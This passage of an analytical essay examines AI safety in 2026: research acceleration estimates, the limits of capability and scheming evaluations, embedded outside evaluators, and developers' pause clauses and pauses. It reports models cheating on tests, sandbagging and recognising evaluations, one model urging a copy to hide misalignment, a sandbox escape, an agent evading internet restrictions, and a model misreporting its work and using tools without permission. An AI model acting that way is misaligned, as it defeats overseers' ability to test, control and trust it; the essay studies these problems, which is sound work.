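These milestones differ, since a model can lead a project while people still supervise it. A company's target is also partly a statement of ambition. But if the earlier dates are roughly right, so was Hobbhahn's timeline, in which AI replaces a top researcher in 2027, and the governments in Plan A would have to reach their deal very soon. Illinois will start requiring annual audits of large developers in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date.

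The best case for a slower timeline comes from records of what AI does inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that software can grade, whereas real research is messy. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete in practice with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

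OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports both sides. It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains for seven months, but most of the longer tasks still needed a person. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A process with many kinds of task can go no faster than its slowest necessary part, so Naam has good reason to doubt forecasts based on benchmarks alone.

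### METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

The time left also depends on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate this, and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

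Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR mainly used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, headcount and AI use, along with benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released.

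METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, which ruled out the usual explanation for the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Both figures can be true, because if AI made a little over half of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole company would move only twice as fast.

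The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and AI may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period, which would make the later one look fast. METR also lists reasons the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

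Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So readers have to trust METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic but depends on companies for access.

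### Why Anthropic's figures seem to disagree with METR's

Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. In a later system card, for Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7x. Infobae notes that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

The conclusion about Opus 5.5 also answers a narrower question than METR's estimate does. METR estimated how much faster progress had become overall, while Anthropic asked whether AI alone had doubled its pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). On METR's central guess, AI had therefore not quite doubled the pace. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval and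 1.4 at the bottom.

Anthropic's public account was still less alarming than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but it matters if a company's duties change at exactly two.

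### From faster research to a self-sustaining loop

A speed-up becomes recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI makes the next arrive sooner. If the next generation took twelve months, the one after six, then three, and so on, every later generation would arrive within two years, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. In practice, something would slow this down, such as a shortage of chips, experiments that can't run faster, or ideas that become harder to find. The important question is whether the slowdown would come before or after AI became too capable for people to supervise.

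METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Amodei said much the same on 30 November, writing that models can't yet build their successors without people but could become able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

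The loop can become dangerous before AI does all the research. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Acceleration can also have causes other than a loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method like this can raise the pace of progress once without raising it again the following year.

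The November estimate surprised people who had written plans around this question. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In the roadmap he wrote with Larsen, the preparation phase ends when AI makes the work of AI research about three times faster. METR measured something slightly different, since faster work doesn't produce equally faster progress. But a company that had planned its preparations around Greenblatt's forecast would have less time than it expected.

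### What AI researchers do well and badly

AI is already good at some safety work, such as finding ways past Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. In that task, a researcher can see at once whether an attempt succeeded, so the AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work.

Much alignment research produces no result that software can mark. Someone has to decide which failure to study, design a test for it, and judge whether a good result means that the model is safe or that the test is poor. METR tried tasks of this kind in November, as described in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models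 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's update also shows rapid gains on coding and other tasks that software can mark.

Reinforcement learning helps explain the difference. Developers can automatically reward a model for writing code that passes its tests, but it's much harder to reward it for choosing a research direction that proves right a year later. Capability research needs judgement too, but a developer can usually find out whether a new training method raised a model's scores. Higher scores are weaker evidence that an alignment method worked, because the method may have taught the model to hide its faults.

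Poor judgement is also harder to notice than poor engineering, which is a problem for plans that rely on automated alignment research. It is obvious when an agent can't write the code, but if the code works and the agent draws a poor conclusion, an expert has to read the finished paper closely to catch the error.

### How a modest difference in speed becomes a large gap

Suppose every year's worth of capability work creates faults that take a year's worth of safety work to fix, with both measured at the speed people work without AI. AI doubles the speed of capability work in the first year, and that speed doubles again every year after. Safety work gets only 50% faster each year. These figures are invented, though the first-year doubling is close to METR's estimate.

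| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability work | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Speed of safety work | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| Capability work so far, in years of unaided work | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Safety work so far, in years of unaided work | 1.5 | 3.75 | 7.1 |
| Safety work still to do | 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.9 |
| Pause needed to catch up at that year's speed | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |

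In this example, safety researchers work faster every year but still fall further behind. The length of the pause matters most, because a company's lead limits how long it can wait. A company with a six-month lead could clear the backlog of safety work if it paused after the first year, but not after the second. Greenblatt and Larsen would rather pause late because models can then do more each month, but here the backlog grows faster than the models' ability to clear it.

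The company could instead move people and computing power to safety. To keep pace, it would need to raise safety work above its original level by a third in the first year, 78% in the second and 137% in the third. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77% more weeks of work on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, close to the increase needed in the example's second year. But progress doesn't grow in strict proportion to the number of people, and the comparison doesn't account for how much OpenAI's capability work grew.

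Outsiders lack even that figure for Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An audited figure for this division would be some of the most direct evidence about whether safety work is keeping pace.

Alignment work might keep pace with capability work. Google DeepMind's researchers expect AI to help both about equally in the near term. One good alignment method could also fix many faults at once, so a year of capability work might require much less than a year of safety work. But some faults may have no quick fix, however fast research moves. MIRI's researchers fear that the hardest faults will appear only in a model too capable to correct, in which case having fewer faults overall would not help much.

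### Can an untrusted model check its successor?

One objection to plans that rely on automated alignment research is that they are circular. Suppose a developer isn't sure that model A is aligned, but needs its help to check model B. If A is misaligned, it might approve a version of B that shares its goals, or overlook a flaw that it could later exploit. B then helps to check C, and people understand less of the work each time. The developer can't trust C because of these checks unless it could already trust A.

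The best reply is that people don't have to trust a checker if they can test it. A developer can plant flaws in the work that A reviews and count how many it reports. If A hides half of the flaws it finds, the chance that it reports all of twenty planted ones is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). The developer can also have the same work reviewed by an older, better-understood model, or by models from different companies, which are less likely to share a hidden goal. And it can rerun A's experiments to check the results.

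These methods can catch a checker that is often dishonest, but they work less well against one that is selective. A model that hides only one flaw in twenty has a 36% chance of reporting all twenty planted ones (0.95²⁰). With sixty planted flaws, that chance falls to 5%. If the model can recognize planted flaws, it can report those and hide the rest, however many the developer adds. Developers also can't plant kinds of flaws they haven't thought of.

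The older model can supervise a new one only if it understands most of what the new one does, so this part of the reply depends on small steps between generations. If the steps are large, the circularity objection becomes much stronger.

Even if the models are honest, people have to do enough checking to know that the methods are working. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, AI made safety researchers ten times as productive, so each researcher produced ten months' worth of work in a month. If checking a result takes a fifth as long as producing it without AI, that work would take two months to check. Researchers who did nothing but check could get through only half of it. The company would have to limit the speed-up to fivefold, find twice as many qualified people, or let AI systems check the rest.

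## The assumption that danger can be measured in time

If alignment work falls behind, a developer has to find out that a model is dangerous before it does harm. Every capability threshold therefore depends on a test that produces a clear result while there is still time to add safeguards or stop. If the result is late or unclear, people inside the company must judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. In 2026, some of the best-known tests stopped producing clear results, and others turned out to be dangerous to run.

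### Models outgrow the tests

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they would take a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

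On 8 May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The likely reason is that too few of the tasks are long. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but these still made up only 31 of the 228.

With so few long tasks, small differences in performance can greatly change the estimate. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, a model that completes 75% of eight-hour tasks (odds of three to one) has a time horizon of 24 hours. A model that completes 85%, or about three more tasks in a set of 31, has a time horizon of about 45 hours.

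Sixteen hours is two working days, but the thresholds for automated AI research concern work that takes teams of researchers months. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 128, more than three working weeks, in a year. METR's tasks could not measure that growth. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a person.

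METR also needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it can't evaluate every release. Easy tests remain useful for weak models, since a model that fails at two-hour tasks won't replace a research team. But once a model passes the easy tests, they can't distinguish a useful assistant from a dangerous one.

### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

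| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest was nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

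The right way to count cheating depends on the danger being measured. A model that steals the answer to a research problem hasn't shown that it can do research, so METR's usual method of recording cheating as failure makes sense for automated R&D. For loss of control, the ability to break into the grading system is part of the danger, so recording it as a failure makes the model look less capable than it is.

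METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but an argument from the trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

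### Models that recognize a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognize tests might have distorted the results. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

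Suppose a model misbehaves 13% of the time, but never when it recognizes a test. It would have to recognize about 97% of tests for its measured rate to fall to 0.4%. That is far more than 20.6%, so the training probably did improve the models' behaviour. However, researchers look for awareness in what a model writes as it reasons, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Testers still run into the problem. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong evaluation awareness and deliberately underperformed in some tests. Muse Spark later recognized tests even more often. In July 2026, Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This comparison is reassuring only if the testers understood the older models, and Apollo Research had found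 that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations.

The usual training methods may make the problem worse. Apollo Research found in July 2026 that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards. Such a model has a reason to behave well when it thinks someone is grading it, but may have none otherwise.

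This makes a good result hard to interpret. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A clean result, such as GPT-6 Astra's with the planted targets, does not rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection.

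### Test scores and real harm

A model can answer questions about a dangerous subject well without making anyone much more dangerous. Researchers tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks, although models of that period did well on written biology tests. Written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, such as handling cells and noticing when a step has gone wrong.

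The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. Very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, which makes a moderate benefit hard to detect. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI. In a group of 76, about four people would succeed, and if AI doubled the rate, about eight would. Chance can easily produce that difference, but a doubling would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying. The trial also provides no evidence about later models, and developers can't run months of laboratory work before every release.

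Tests of safeguards can mislead in the other direction. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic criticized single-question tests. In the paper's example, a user gradually gets help with a romance scam by claiming to be finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, so a test that marks the answers separately would miss the scam. Even a small error rate adds up over a long conversation. If its mistakes are independent, a model that wrongly complies with 2% of requests has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in twenty requests (1 − 0.98²⁰).

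Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations and failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This produces too many conversations for people to grade, so developers need AI judges, but a judge may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. In a separate Anthropic test, a model assessing proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers in only 60% of cases.

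### Testing can itself cause harm

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. Tests by Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real organizations in 2026. ITPro reports that "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models acting outside the intended boundaries.

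Testers can't remove this risk without making the results less useful. If they leave a model's safeguards on, they can't measure its full capabilities. If they cut the model off from the internet, they learn less about how it would attack real systems. Developers also need to test their most capable models most thoroughly, and those models are the most dangerous to test.

### What outsiders can learn from inside a company

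Some of these problems are easier to investigate with access to more than the finished model. Evaluators can use training data to check whether a model has already seen the test questions, earlier versions to find when it began to recognize tests, and records of everyday use to see how it behaves outside them. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

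METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows the limits of the older arrangement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model with and without its usual guardrails, along with its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. It also said an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model is merely learning to evade its monitors.

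Outside evaluators working inside a company can find flaws that its staff have missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to accept embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they would have "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms METR received at Anthropic in October. thezvi quotes the terms OpenAI agreed to in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

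| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A defined task for each organization |
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and much the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data, monitoring records and other material for each task |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo Research can talk to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
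| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | For Apollo Research, confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo Research will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect them; Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |

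Anthropic's terms are more open, but METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is also creating two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the risks from chemical and biological weapons.

### OpenAI's four assignments

Apollo Research has the most ambitious assignment at OpenAI. Six people will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers. They will examine four claims:

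- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims outline a safety case. Only the second depends mainly on artificial tests, so a model that recognized every test would undermine that claim, but the evidence from training and everyday work would remain.

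METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that it proposed a much broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

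The rules on interviews could still keep an important finding out of Apollo Research's reports. Suppose an employee tells the team that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run. Apollo Research can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if the team can verify it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the agreed access doesn't cover the logs, the team can only report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

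### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired objected to the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI said it fired the researchers for improperly sharing information while working with an outside safety group, thezvi notes. The firings may therefore discourage staff from speaking freely.

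Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors could use OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to interview staff. Colleagues' conversations often reveal problems that formal documents omit, and assessors can't request records of a problem they don't know about. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

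Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the assessment is not independent because OpenAI has too much control over its scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. They let OpenAI withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

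OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there was a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

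This is a fair defence of the programme as a pilot. Secrecy also has legitimate purposes, since evaluators with deep access attract thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But OpenAI's reply doesn't reconcile the terms with Altman's pledge, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without first asking the company.

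Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares itself to large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach had already run into this difficulty. Mother Jones reports that three outsiders had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

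Both companies also choose their own evaluators. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they may not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Even so, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid a dispute. METR's later estimate of research speed at Anthropic also showed that a company without a veto can still redact most of the evidence readers need to check a conclusion.

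### Which thresholds developers can test today

Developers can test cyber capabilities better than other dangerous capabilities, because a model either breaks into a system or doesn't. Staff can also prepare new targets when the old ones become too easy, as OpenAI did for Astra. The difficulties are containing the model and deciding how many successful attacks mean it has crossed a threshold.

For known biological weapons, developers can tell when a model is too weak to help much. Once a model scores well on written tests, they have to estimate how much of the information it provides a novice could use in a laboratory, and a trial that could measure this takes too long to repeat for every model. For novel weapons, the most direct test would be to build one, so developers have to rely instead on tests of separate steps and the judgement of experts, who may disagree about whether the model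 could complete the whole project.

Tests can also show that a weak model is far from automating AI research. For the leading models, records of real work are better evidence than short tasks, but they show a speed-up only after it has begun. METR's range of estimates for Anthropic extends well to either side of a doubling, which makes it too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at that level. A developer that waited for a clear result could cross the threshold months before it acted. OpenAI avoided this delay with Astra's cyber abilities by tightening security as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

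Misalignment is the hardest to test because experiments can prove that a model sometimes misbehaves but not that it never will. A model that misbehaves in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰), yet it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. Running more tests raises the chance of catching such a model only if it can't tell them from real work.

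## The assumption that someone will stop in time

A test that reveals a danger early helps only if someone holds the model back. Most plans leave that decision to the developer, which loses revenue and falls behind its rivals if it stops. Developers paused training and withheld models in 2026, but mostly after an incident or by choice, and rarely because a written clause clearly required it.

### The pause clauses side by side

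| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A model that crosses the automated R&D threshold, or soon will | A model that reaches the Critical level | A model at a critical level with unacceptable remaining risk | A model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe |
| What stops | Development and deployment | Further development | Release and high-risk internal use; development only if security falls short | Development at critical risk, deployment at high risk |
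| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can overrule them | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, for release |
| What ends it | A strong argument that the risk is contained, safeguards as good as rivals', or the loss of a significant lead | Specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | Finished risk assessments and validated safeguards |
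| Whether it depends on competitors | Yes: Anthropic must be clearly ahead, or all close rivals must have strong safeguards | Partly: OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Partly: rivals' weaker safeguards can count in favour of release | No explicit condition |

OpenAI's clause is the most automatic, because it requires a halt based on a model's level of ability alone. The others also require a judgement about risk or the developer's position in the race. All four companies decide for themselves whether a pause has been triggered and when it ends.

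### When "I will stop if you stop" works

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause for a year. The table shows what each month is worth to them, on an invented scale that counts both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both would rather pause together than race together. But if neither can see what the other is doing, each does better by continuing, whatever the other chooses. So both continue, and each gets 1 a month.

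Now suppose each developer promises to pause for as long as the other does, and inspectors check. A developer that cheats gets 4 a month until the inspectors catch it. The other then resumes work, and both get 1 a month. A cheat caught after two months ends the year with 18 (2 × 4 + 10 × 1), instead of the 36 it would have got by pausing. A developer gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. Inspections can therefore be far from perfect as long as they catch cheating quickly, unless two months of secret work would give the cheat a lead that nobody could close.

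A developer that is more afraid of a catastrophe might value racing alone at only 2. On these numbers, it would prefer to pause if it thought the other developer was at least slightly more likely than not to pause too.

The two developers also need the same trigger for stopping. If the pace of progress tripled at both companies, Anthropic would have passed its threshold for automated R&D, which is a doubling, but OpenAI would not have reached its threshold of a fivefold increase. If each had promised to stop if the other stopped, both could then continue without breaking that promise.

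The written clauses are further from this ideal than they look. Those that mention rivals refer to the rivals' safeguards, not to whether the rivals stop, so if one company weakens its protections, the clauses can allow others to do the same.

In the summer of 2026, company leaders came closer to offering a mutual pause. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had, within days of one another, each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All these statements were conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first. The proposals also didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would settle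 disputes, so a company could support a pause indefinitely without ever having to begin one.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Announced | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
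| OpenAI, late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, in that version |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox. The company used the two weeks to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The Preparedness Framework may have played a part, since OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. But the company attributed the slowdown to the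 growing risk of developing and testing models internally, which the framework hardly covers. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

Nothing in the framework called for the September pause. An agent in a training task had found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* adds that users' images leaked as a result, and that OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorized access to government websites. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. Outsiders can't estimate by how much, because it was still unclear after OpenAI's policy essay of 30 November whether the pause had ended.

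In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base.

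The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at the High or Critical level, so it might have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Altman described the decision as "normal course", since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could keep selling it. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers loved and that failed only the safety tests.

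Anthropic disclosed the pause in its training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, along with a halt to outside cyber evaluations. Its delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is the best example of a company stopping voluntarily. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay, The Straits Times reports. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. In the meantime, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

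Sceptics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and then described the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan but detailed account, quotes one who says so. It also reports that Anthropic had told investors in late October that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A company can face lawsuits over what it tells investors, so the safety explanation is probably at least partly true. But Anthropic did not say that its Responsible Scaling Policy required the delay. It disclosed the delay before telling investors in November that it had met the automated R&D threshold, which triggers the policy's commitments to delay.

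The written clauses in the companies' policies explain little of what happened in 2026. This counts partly in the companies' favor, since they acted in situations their policies did not cover. It also means that nobody has yet seen a developer stop because a test result crossed a threshold, when there was no embarrassing incident and a rival was close behind.

### The length of the pauses and the length of the leads

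In his November essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about 15% of its lead in a two-week pause and 46% in a six-week pause. Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead.

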